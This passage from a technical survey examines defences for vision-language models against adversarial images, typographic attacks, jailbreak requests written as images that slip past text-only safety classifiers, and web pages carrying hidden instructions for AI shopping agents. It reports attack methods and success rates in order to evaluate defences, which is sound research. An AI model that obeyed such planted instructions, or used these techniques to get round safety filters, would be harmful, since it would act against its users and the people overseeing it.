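Against PGD, the response-profile detector scored 16.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12 points lower on STL-10 than in the first test. The attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because in the second test the researchers also generated new attacks for each detector and gave every detector the same sample budget.

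They also don't give the attack's objective or explain how it balanced evading detection against fooling the classifier, so a better attack might lower the scores further. Still, 82.4% is a better guide to security than 98.9%.

### Distance from clean images

The other four detectors in that table measure how unusual an image's embedding is. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply the same four measures to CLIP and similar models. The simplest is the average distance to the nearest few embeddings in a batch of clean images. Kernel density estimates how crowded the surrounding region is, and local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly neighbours become more numerous with distance. The Mahalanobis distance is

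M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

where z is the image's embedding, μ is the average clean embedding and Σ describes how clean embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose they typically vary by 0.1 in one direction and by 0.01 in another. A shift of 0.05 is unremarkable in the first direction but five times the normal variation in the second.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that this suits CLIP-style models because most of the variation in their embeddings lies along a few directions. They found that this pattern is stronger in several such models than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. A perturbation tends to push an embedding in directions that clean images rarely use. They prove, under assumptions about this tendency, that an attack moves an image's embedding farther, on average, from that of a random clean image.

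The result is about averages, so a particular attack may behave differently. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a distance-based detector moved images well inside the region of their wrong label, and Sawai and Zhou kept their attacked embeddings at the usual average position along one direction. An attacker who knows about GeoDetect could similarly add the distance it measures to the search for an attack.

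Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report reliable detection across several models, including against adaptive attacks. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector-aware comparison, the same four measures scored between 62% and 78% on individual attacks. However, Vashagh and Razavi-Far were promoting a rival method, and their results depend on how carefully they tuned each measure. GeoDetect's simpler measures take about 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 29 milliseconds for response profiles.

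### Attention during an irrelevant question

A VLM's internal states can also provide a second view of an image. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) asks the VLM an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignores the answer. It records how much attention the model gives each part of the image when producing the first word. In InstructBLIP, the main test model, this gives one value for each of 32 image vectors in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 values in total. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images then uses these values to tell the two apart.

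At ε = 8/255, PIP caught 96.5% of the type of attack it was trained on, with about 1% false positives. It caught all attacks aimed at the image encoder, but flagged 10% of clean images in that test. Asking three questions and requiring two alarms reduced the false positive rate to about 1%. PIP caught fewer attacks with smaller perturbations, 83% at 4/255 and 38% at 2/255.

PIP also caught 98% to 100% of images from a published black-box attack on commercial chatbots, with 4% to 11% false positives. It needs the VLM's attention values, so a company that rents a model through an interface usually can't use it. Each VLM also needs its own classifier.

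Zhang, Xie and colleagues did not test an informed attacker. They found that a simple rule using only two of the 1,024 numbers was right 88% of the time, which shows how clear the difference is. But it also suggests that an attacker with the model's weights might evade much of the detector by controlling only a few attention values.

### Costs and adaptive tests compared

The costs in this table come from different computers and models, so they are only a rough guide.

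| Detector | What it compares | Access to the protected model | Cost per image | Test against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Similarity to the request before and after denoising | None | About 1 second extra | None |
| JailGuard | Answers to altered copies | Queries | 8 to 9 times the normal answering time | None in the two comparisons with CIDER |
| MirrorCheck | The image and a picture made from the answer | Queries | About 15 seconds | Full knowledge, but ten image-target pairs in the main test |
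| VALD | Embeddings of altered copies, then answers | Image encoder and queries | 0.1 seconds extra for most clean images, 21 for flagged ones | None, though one attack anticipated crops |
| Response profiles | Scores with 70 prompts, and altered copies | Image and text encoders | 29 milliseconds | Three attacks, with few details |
| GeoDetect | The embedding and those of clean images | Image encoder | About 6 milliseconds for the simpler measures | Reported by its developers; 62–78% AUROC in a rival's test |
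| PIP | Attention during an irrelevant question | Internal attention values | One extra question | None |

If the adaptive test is weak or missing, readers can use Tramèr's theorem to check whether a claimed result is plausible against every attack within the budget. For example, if a detector guarding the most accurate ImageNet classifier had missed-attack and false-alarm rates at 8/255 that added up to less than about 29 percentage points, it would imply a new record for robustness. This limit is only a rough check for VLMs that answer in free text.

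At 8/255, PIP's total is 4.5 points for the kind of attack it was trained on, and about 1 point for attacks on the image encoder when it uses three questions. VALD's total is between 4 and 16 points, mostly measured on attacks with twice that budget. MirrorCheck's best result, 99% accuracy on BLIP-2, implies a total of about 2 points. None of these totals would pass if the same rates held for a labelling task and for every possible attack. They more likely reflect how the detectors perform against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. MirrorCheck's total is 30 points on LLaVA, which just passes, and 66 on MiniGPT-4.

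The response-profile detector can be compared with classifiers because it protects one. In the first CIFAR-10 test, it missed about 7% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images, at a budget of about 10/255. If CLIP also mislabels around 10% of clean photos, these results imply a classifier with 78% robust accuracy at 5/255. That is plausible, since the best known classifier probably reaches a little over 80% at that budget. It would still be surprising, because the best classifier needed extensive adversarial training, while this system is an ordinary CLIP model with a small network attached.

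The detector-aware result passes easily, because an AUROC of 82.4% normally means that the miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to at least 35 percentage points. GeoDetect's four measures also pass, based on their scores in that comparison.

The theorem is of little use for CIDER's and JailGuard's results on jailbreaks. Only a well-designed adaptive attack can test those.

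## Which attacks leave the image and text in agreement?

A consistency check detects only disagreement, so it misses attacks that don't lower the similarity between image and text. Adversarial illusions use optimization to create a falsely high similarity score. Other attacks don't need to do this, because the image and text either really do agree or differ in a way that CLIP barely represents.

### Readable words in a picture

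In a typographic attack, an attacker places readable words in an image to change how a model interprets or acts on it. Goh and colleagues described the effect in CLIP in 2021. If someone sticks a note reading "lamp" on a mug, CLIP may match the photo to "a lamp" better than to "a mug". *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) compared CLIP with a conventional image classifier. The classifier was sensitive to texture, while CLIP favoured written text over texture.

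According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), VLMs that use CLIP's image encoder, such as LLaVA, are likely to inherit CLIP's weakness to typographic attacks. If LLaVA calls a mug labeled "lamp" a lamp, a CLIP check compares "a lamp" with a photo that contains the word "lamp" and gives the pair a good score.

A different encoder probably wouldn't help, because the note isn't tuned to any particular one. *Dyslexify* (2025) measured how well CLIP-style encoders register written words. The researchers pasted the name of a wrong category onto each photo, then trained a simple classifier to recover that name from the encoder's internal vectors. At the final layer, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time for every OpenCLIP model they tested, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG.

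These words also change what models answer. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 models on a large set of real typographic attacks, which lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Digitally added words had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so an attacker can test a label on a computer before printing it.

Several research groups have tried to stop CLIP from relying on written words. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists some of their methods, including a learned prefix for CLIP's text prompts and Dyslexify's search for the parts of the network that process writing, and adds a method that needs no labelled examples. An encoder that ignored writing could check the mug photo better, since "a lamp" would no longer match it. But it would probably give low scores to correct answers about signs,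 receipts and screenshots, which people often ask VLMs to read.

### Harmful requests written as images

An attacker can also put a whole request in the picture. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) wrote 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images and told four VLMs to follow the instructions in them. They also measured how close each image's embedding was to the embedding of the same request as text, using two recent encoders, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, not the original CLIP.

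The table shows how often the VLMs gave a harmful answer. The last row gives the cosine similarity s = 1 − d²/2, calculated from the average JinaCLIP distance d.

| | Typed as text | Image, 6-pixel letters | Image, 10-pixel letters | Image, 28-pixel letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0.3% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 1% | 22% | 18% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85% | 15% | 74% | 75% |
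| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49% | 24% | 43% | 46% |
| Similarity of the image to its request | – | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Across twelve letter sizes, attacks worked better when the image was closer to its text, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the encoder and the VLM. Most of this correlation is probably due to whether the VLM could read the letters at all. From 10 to 28 pixels, image-text similarity kept rising, but attack success barely changed and fell slightly on Claude.

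This relationship makes low similarity between the image and the request a poor sign of an attack. A check that flagged it would catch attacks whose text was too small to read and miss the ones that worked. In practice, the operator wouldn't have the request as separate text, so the check would have to compare the image with either the typed message, which only tells the VLM to follow the image, or the VLM's answer, which would usually be about the same subject as the words in the picture.

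Checks that compare altered copies of an image would probably struggle too. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, added noise lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2 percentage points on every VLM, and moderate blur lowered it by at most about 5. Heavy blur cut the rate on Mistral from 75% to 27%, but it would also make ordinary documents hard to read.

The success rates call for some caution because the researchers turned off the providers' guardrails for the three commercial models, and their judge counted any useful information as a success, even with warnings attached. GPT-4o and Claude were more likely to comply with typed requests than with the same requests as images. Putting a request in an image therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to comply, but it does bypass filters that check only typed text.

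### Safety classifiers that can't see the image

Many operators screen requests with a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful ones. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these classifiers, four of which read only text. They turned 100 harmful requests into images in six formats, including faint text, flowcharts and text scattered over a grid, and paired the images with a harmless typed message.

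WildGuard, one of the text-only classifiers, blocked no images in five of the formats. It blocked 52% in the sixth, where the typed message still contained part of the request. The researchers then had the protected VLM transcribe each image and restate the request in plain English for the classifier. They report that this raised block rates from zero to between 67% and 90%. Scattered text was an exception because the short restatement lost the connection between the pieces. WildGuard blocked only 29% of those images after the restatement, but 84% when it also screened the transcript.

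Transcription also gave the classifiers the text in harmless images. The next table shows how many percentage points block rates rose when the classifiers received the plain transcript.

| Classifier | Rise on attack images | Rise on harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 70 | 9 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (already sees images) | 17 | 28 |

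The harmless requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals, so the classifiers would wrongly block ordinary requests less often. LlamaGuard-3 gained almost as much as Qwen3Guard on attacks and wrongly blocked far fewer harmless images.

Blocking one attack route also leaves others open. Zhang and colleagues added five ways to disguise a request as text and counted an attack as successful if any of the eleven disguises worked. With no defence, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded for 89% of requests. Transcription, restatement and screening of both versions with WildGuard cut this to 43%, but the system then refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the VLM alone. With LlamaGuard-3 instead of WildGuard, attacks succeeded for 49% of requests and the system refused 36% of harmless ones. None of the 30 combinations they tested cut attack success to 40% while refusing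 fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

An attacker who tried to hide the text from the transcriber gained no measurable advantage. When the text was too faint to transcribe, the VLM under attack couldn't read it either, much as with the 6-pixel letters.

The same study tested CIDER, which compares an image's similarity to the request before and after denoising, but the researchers later found that their version had compared the wrong CLIP embeddings. They corrected the error but had not rerun the test, so their results are not evidence about CIDER as published. The faulty version's AUROC on the six image formats was 51.5%, about the same as guessing. At its most aggressive setting, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 26.5% to 36% without reducing the share of requests that the attacker could break. A correct version might do better, but CIDER looks for optimized noise, which plain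 letters don't contain.

### Instructions that fit the scene

A white image full of instructions looks unusual, but instructions can also appear where people expect writing, such as on a street sign, a product label or a web page.

Suppose a VLM is shopping for someone, and a web page contains an instruction for AI assistants to choose the most expensive vacuum cleaner. If the VLM follows it, the description "a web page comparing vacuum cleaners" and the answer "I have ordered the most expensive vacuum cleaner on the page" are both accurate and agree with the image. The order conflicts with what the user wanted, but comparing the image with the answer doesn't test for that.

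Searching for regions that look out of place is no more reliable here. *Not What You Asked For* describes SceneTAP, an attack in which a language model plans the wording and placement of misleading text so that the result looks natural. SceneTAP misled leading VLMs even when the researchers placed the text in physical surroundings.

Google's classifier for hidden email instructions suits this case better because it checks the model's planned action against the user's request. It could catch the unwanted vacuum cleaner if the user had asked for a cheap one, but perhaps not if the user had asked only for "a good vacuum cleaner".

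### Suffixes scored by CLIP

An adversarial suffix typed into a prompt has no visual content to compare with an image. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a dog and types a harmful request followed by a suffix. The text probably gets a low image-text score with the photo, but so would a harmless, unrelated question such as "What time is it in Tokyo?" The suffix might shift the score a little, but there is no reason to expect the shift always to be in the same direction. The attacker could also attach a picture that matches the request, or omit the picture, which leaves no image-text pair to score.

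CLIP's text encoder may not process the suffix at all. Its limit is 76 tokens, so a program may cut off the end of a long prompt, including the suffix. The score is then the same with and without the attack. An encoder with a higher limit would avoid this problem, but the image would still contain nothing to compare with the suffix. A perplexity filter is better for detecting suffixes because it scores the string itself.

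Putting the suffix in an image doesn't create a mismatch either, because a picture of nonsense text can still match that text. Of Balakrishnan and colleagues' 1,000 requests, 229 contained suffixes found by Zou and colleagues' search method. As images, these requests had a similarity of about 0.41 to their own text, compared with 0.36 for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. They worked far less often on GPT-4o as images (5%) than as typed text (76%), but about equally often on Qwen3-VL (73% and 72%).

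### Word order, relations, counts and negation

CLIP can also give a high score to a false description if it names the right things. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced a test of this, in which a model must pick an image's correct caption over four scrambled versions. Another test, Winoground, uses pairs of images whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "a mug on a book" and "a book on a mug". According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP-style encoders do only slightly better than chance on Winoground and also count unreliably. *ReCLIP* (2022) used artificial scenes and found that CLIP's scores were largely unaffected by whether one object was to the left or right of another, or in front of or behind it.

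CLIP-style encoders often fail to handle negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP-style encoders could pick the correct description of an image from four options. The best score in their main comparison was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one set of photos, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option described what was in the image, but only 3% of the time when it described what was missing.

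A score of 3% is far below chance, so CLIP must systematically score wrong answers higher than right ones. Many of the wrong answers it chose were sentences that denied something visible. For a photo of a cat, "This image does not include a cat" apparently matches well just because it mentions a cat. An attack that made a VLM deny seeing a pedestrian could get a high consistency score in the same way, because the denial contains the word "pedestrian".

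Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement with larger encoders (they tested models with 86 million to 632 million parameters) or with SigLIP. Training on millions of synthetic captions with negation raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%. However, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some encoders trained this way collapse and match texts to unrelated images.

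Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that more data can't fully solve these problems. They start from the requirement that an image of two objects should match the name of each object and no others. The best vector for such an image, they show, is roughly the sum of the vectors for the two objects, scaled to length 1. If colours add in the same way, then

red cube and blue ball: red + cube + blue + ball
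blue cube and red ball: blue + cube + red + ball

The two sums are identical, so any caption scores the same with both pictures. Kang and colleagues give similar proofs for spatial relations and negation. They conclude that no space of this kind can represent basic content correctly and also handle any of the other three.

This is probably too strong a claim about real encoders. Matching the right objects only requires them to score higher than the others, and a vector slightly away from the exact sum could do that while recording which colour belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) supports this. As its title indicates, the problem appears when CLIP compares an image with a text, not within the image or text embeddings alone. Some of the missing information may therefore be in the vectors, but ordinary cosine similarity doesn't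 use it.

Under either explanation, a CLIP consistency check offers little protection against a false answer that keeps the right objects and changes only their order, number, position or presence.

### Innocent images and text that disagree

Many harmless inputs pair an image with text that doesn't seem to match it. A meme may put a line about Monday mornings under a photo of a wet cat, and the joke depends on the mismatch. A photo of an iceberg might illustrate an article about hidden costs. The sentence "Exports fell after 2008" may correctly describe a chart that shows only a line and some numbers. Someone may also ask about a holiday photo and then ask an unrelated question about train times in the same conversation.

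True denials are another likely source of false alarms. If a user asks whether there is a dog in a photo of an empty beach, "There is no dog" is correct, but CLIP may give that answer a low score because it mentions a dog and the photo doesn't contain one. The same weakness would help an attacker who makes a VLM deny seeing something that is there.

The share of harmless images whose text doesn't describe them, such as some memes and charts, varies by service. If it is 2% and the check flags half of them, these alone produce a false-positive rate of about 1%, which is too high for a large service. With a lower threshold, the check would flag fewer memes and charts but miss more false descriptions.

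An operator could instead apply the check only when the text is meant to describe the picture, as in captioning. That would avoid most false alarms from jokes and unrelated questions. But the check would then not run on attacks that aim to get a harmful answer or make the model obey a hidden instruction, since those outputs don't usually claim to describe the image.

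## What would make multimodal detection more robust?

A usable detector has to catch attacks without raising too many false alarms. The service described earlier receives a million images a day, 100 of them attacks. If its detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images, it will catch 80 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 630 will be real. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewers would need more than 400 hours a day to check them all.

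For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. Most of the detectors described so far had rates of 1% or more.

A second detector could examine only the flagged images. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first detector's. Then 72 attacks and about 500 false alarms remain, so about one alarm in eight is real. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because an unusual but harmless image, such as a meme, may confuse both detectors.

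These calculations also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detectors. An attacker who knows about them can push the 80% much lower, so the components need to be harder to fool as well as more accurate.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training makes ordinary classifiers harder to fool, and it can do the same for CLIP's image encoder. For each training photo, the developer searches for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit, then adjusts the encoder to reduce the perturbation's effect.

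Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two versions of this idea. The older one, TeCoA, uses labelled photos. It trains the encoder to match each attacked photo to its correct label, written as a caption such as "a photo of a dog". Let f_k = cos( I(x + δ), T(t_k) ) be the photo's score with caption k. Leaving out a scaling constant, TeCoA minimizes the average over the training photos of

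max over δ of −log [ exp(f_y) / Σₖ exp(f_k) ], with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where y is the correct label. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems. The formula includes only the captions for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so training can distort how photos match every other text. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding. VLMs don't ignore it, so they may perform badly if training changes the lengths.

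Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It minimizes

max over δ of ‖ I(x + δ) − I₀(x) ‖², with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where I₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. The new encoder learns to give an attacked photo the embedding that CLIP gave the clean one. Training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

The table gives average accuracy on 13 sets of labelled images that were not used for the extra training.

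| Encoder | Clean | Attacked, ε = 2/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE gives up less clean accuracy than TeCoA for similar protection, but the loss is still 6 to 12 percentage points.

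A FARE encoder can replace LLaVA's original image encoder without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact texts, such as advice to sell all stocks because markets were crashing. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack worked in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the FARE encoder trained at that budget.

FARE does much worse at twice the budget. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that targeted attacks at 8/255 again mostly succeeded against it. They also ran a strong untargeted attack at 8/255 on LLaVA with several encoders and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles human-written ones (higher is better).

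| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Questions right, clean | Questions right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 55% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 49% | 14% |
| Trained on attacked web images from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 | 52% | 26% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49% | 30% |

The encoder in the last two rows was trained on web-scale attacked images and captions, without requiring its embeddings to stay close to CLIP's. Malik and colleagues think this requirement limits how robust FARE can become. Without it, the developer has to train the VLM around the new encoder. A separate consistency checker should avoid this training, because it needs only an image encoder and a text encoder that match each other.

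Adversarial training of the language model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, it cut the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score on attacked images at zero.

Researchers have proposed many successors to TeCoA and FARE. Hossain and Imteaj, in *SLADE*, train the encoder to keep stable both the embedding of the whole image and the embeddings of its separate parts. On a larger LLaVA model attacked at 4/255, SLADE's caption score was 96.3 and FARE's was 90.5. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) proposes adversarial training that stays closer to CLIP's original training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods. TeCoA had the lowest accuracy on clean images in nearly every test, so later methods have reduced that loss of accuracy.

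Freezing CLIP and training only a few extra input vectors takes less compute. Feng, Wu and colleagues do this in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, and also penalize changes in which parts of the image and the caption influence the decision. Their method needs a list of labels and some examples of each, so it suits classification better than checking free-text answers.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Schlarmann and colleagues measured a caption score of 40.9 for FARE on COCO photos at 4/255, while Malik and colleagues measured 67.2 and Hossain and Imteaj measured 90.5. Image resolution and model size explain some of the difference, but attack strength probably explains more. When Malik and colleagues changed only the attack, FARE's score at 8/255 fell from 48.6 to 17.9.

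Robustness to perturbations doesn't make an encoder more reliable in general. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP models on naturally difficult images, and the robust versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Using a robust encoder as the checker

A robust encoder is better at comparing images with each other. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used CLIP models to judge which of two pictures looks more like a third. An ordinary CLIP model agreed with people 85.1% of the time on clean images and 0% of the time under attack at 4/255. FARE, a form of adversarial training, raised agreement to 91.1% on clean images and 71.8% under attack. Adversarial training rarely improves clean performance, as it did here.

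They also built a filter that compares each image with known safe and unsafe ones. The attacker perturbed unsafe images at 8/255 to make them pass as safe. The filter was still right 75% of the time with a robust encoder, but less than 40% with other encoders. On clean images, all the main filters were right more than 90% of the time. MirrorCheck, which compares a photo with a picture generated from the VLM's answer, could also use a robust encoder.

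There is less evidence about comparing images with text. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes perturbations of only 2/255 that made ordinary CLIP score pure noise as a better match for a text than good pictures of what it described. A robust variant of CLIP still scored the good pictures higher.

An inequality from Schlarmann and colleagues helps estimate how much FARE could improve a consistency check. If the clean photo's CLIP embedding has length r, and the FARE encoder's embedding of the attacked photo is a distance d from it, then their similarity scores with any text differ by at most 2d/r. When d is 5% of r, an attack can raise a false caption's score by at most 0.10, less than the typical gap of about 0.15 between a good match and an unrelated caption. Training reduces d on average but doesn't guarantee a limit for a new photo.

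FARE also trains its encoder to reproduce CLIP's embeddings of clean images, so the encoder probably shares CLIP's weaknesses. Readable words in an image and changes in the text's word order would probably still mislead a checker that uses it. The encoder's lower accuracy on clean images could also cause more false alarms.

The text encoder can also be a weak point. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder on altered sentences. For each sentence, their program tries a space in up to 50 random positions, picks the position that moves the embedding farthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. It rejects changes that create a new English word, since those could change the meaning.

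With a robust text encoder, accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. Only models with both a robust image encoder and a robust text encoder resisted attacks on both images and text. Robustness to text attacks matters most when the attacker writes the caption or question that the checker uses. However, the one-character result is weak evidence about robustness to adversarial suffixes, because a 20-token suffix is a much larger change.

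### Repairing the image before use

A test-time defence leaves the encoder unchanged and alters the image, or the way CLIP classifies it, just before use. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, counter the attacker's perturbation with one of their own:

1. The defence changes the image slightly to move its embedding away from where the attack left it.
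2. It makes mirrored and noisy copies, and averages CLIP's predictions for them to get a provisional label.
3. It searches for a correction of up to 4/255 that raises the image's similarity to the provisional label and lowers its similarity to the closest competing label.
4. It applies the correction, makes mirrored and noisy copies again, and averages the predictions for the final answer.

On 16 labelled image datasets attacked at 1/255, this method raised CLIP's average accuracy from 2.7% to 51.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only about 1 percentage point, and each image took about 13 milliseconds. At 4/255, accuracy under attack was 27.9%.

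TeCoA reached only 26.5% and FARE 20.0% in the test at 1/255, but Liu and colleagues had trained both with a weak two-step attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA performs better when trained with ten steps.

More importantly, the comparison also favours the test-time defence because the attacker knew less about it. An attacker with a robust encoder's weights has access to the whole defence. Liu and colleagues call some of their attacks adaptive, but their attacker had CLIP's weights and no access to the correction steps. An attacker who knew these steps would run them while searching for a perturbation that survives them.

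Malik and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the image. It raised an ordinary LLaVA model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The noise partly undid the attack, raising the similarity between the features of the attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71.

The defence still worked when the attacker averaged over noisy copies during the search, but Malik and colleagues report that it fails against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access. Warning the model in its prompt that the image might be altered barely helped against their strongest attack.

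### What randomized smoothing can guarantee

Noise can provide a mathematical guarantee if the defender tests enough noisy copies and takes a majority vote. This is called randomized smoothing. In a consistency check, the text stays fixed, and the program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value before calculating the image-text score. Let p be the chance that a noisy copy passes the check. If p is above one half, the image passes the vote, and so does every other image within a distance

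R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The guarantee is useful because it covers the original photo, which the operator never sees. If an attacker changed the photo by less than R and the altered photo passes the check with a given description, the original would pass with it too. So the perturbation can't have created the match, though CLIP may still be wrong about the original.

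The problem is that R is small. Noise with σ = 0.25 is already heavy on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If 10,000 copies with this noise all pass, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which makes R about 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8.

An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image equally can change each by only 0.8/388, or about half a step out of 255, before exceeding that distance (388 is the square root of 150,528). Covering a budget of 8/255 per value would require an R of about 12.2 and a noise level σ of about 3.8. That σ is nearly four times the whole range from black to white, which is too much noise for any encoder to recognize a photo.

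Smoothing the similarity score instead of the detector's decision gives an even weaker guarantee. If the cosine similarity is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and q is its average over the noise, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can change Φ⁻¹(q) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Raising a similarity from 0.15 to 0.30 raises q from 0.575 to 0.65 and Φ⁻¹(q) by only about 0.2. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee rules out such an increase only for perturbations shorter than 0.05. CLIP's scores are so close together that a small change in q is enough to make a bad match look like a good one.

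Smoothing is also slow. Processing 10,000 copies of an image takes 100 seconds at 10 milliseconds per copy. If the defender smooths a VLM's answers instead and each answer takes 3 seconds, one image takes more than eight hours. The answers must also reduce to a fixed set of options, such as whether or not the model reports a red light, so that they can be counted as votes.

Some networks have a robustness guarantee built in. Croce and colleagues discuss LipSim, whose embedding can never change more than the image does, so it needs no noisy copies of the image. They report that this greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

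None of these guarantees covers a patch. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and changing each by half the full range moves the image a distance of about 28, compared with an R of 0.8. Certified masking suits patches better because its guarantee assumes a limit on the patch's area rather than its strength.

Writing a word by turning 1,000 white pixels black moves the image by an L2 distance of about 55. Even a larger R wouldn't solve this problem, because the word really is in the picture, and a check that reads it correctly will accept an answer that repeats it.

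### Removing the parts of an image that an attack needs

Another defence works inside the VLM, after the encoder has turned the image into vectors. In *Localization then Neutralization* (International Conference on Machine Learning), Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied images that make a VLM follow an attacker's instructions. Setting most short runs of image vectors to zero didn't affect the attack, but zeroing certain narrow runs stopped it.

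Their defence looks for the important vectors without knowing what the attacker wants. For each image vector eⱼ, it calculates

sⱼ = ‖ ∇ ‖h‖ ‖

where h is the internal state from which the VLM predicts the first word of its answer, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to eⱼ. The score is high if a small change to that vector would greatly change the size of h. The defence sets the highest-scoring 5% of vectors to zero, and the VLM answers using the rest. This adds about 0.2 seconds to a 3.3-second answer and hardly affects ordinary tasks.

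One defence, tested on three VLMs, cut the success rate of one family of attacks from between 91% and 99.6% to at most 1.6%. It also stopped every attack that used a patch in a fixed position. The success rate of a patch that worked in many positions fell only from 48% to 14%.

In the same tests, rebuilding the image with a generative model stopped every attack, but it damaged text in the image. For example, when asked for the total price of two bottles of wine, the VLM answered $233.98 instead of $249.98.

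Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, but one of their experiments suggests where such an attacker might start. When the attacker's chosen text began with the same word as the normal answer, 25% of attacks survived the defence, compared with 1% otherwise.

The results without a perturbation limit also call for caution. The defence blocked every attack in two of these tests, even though an attacker with no limit can submit any picture. This is probably because the researchers optimized the images against the unprotected model.

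### Combining layers

Zhang and colleagues also compared defences against jailbreaks. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded. The BAP, UMK and JPS attacks alter both the image and the text.

| Defence | Perturbation, ε = 16/255 | Perturbation, no limit | BAP | UMK | JPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 97% | 31% | 98% | 99% |
| CIDER (compares the image before and after denoising) | 21% | 95% | 31% | 0% | 5% |
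| JailGuard (compares answers to altered copies) | 1% | 1% | 23% | 26% | 25% |
| ECSO (replaces the image with a text description) | 6% | 14% | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| Removing 5% of image vectors | 0% | 1% | 21% | 25% | 10% |

CIDER stopped every UMK attack but almost none of the unconstrained perturbations. Removing image vectors stopped nearly all of those perturbations, but 25% of UMK attacks still succeeded. Combining the two might stop more attacks than either alone, but the comparison didn't include that combination. None of the five setups compared was very effective against BAP.

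Layering detectors also increases false alarms. If three detectors each flag a different 1% of clean images, and any alarm blocks the image, the system blocks about 3% of clean images, or 30,000 in a million. Requiring all three to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but an attacker would then need to fool only one of them. A compromise is to use a fast detector to choose which images get a slower check, as in the example at the start of this section, though any attack the fast detector misses still gets through.

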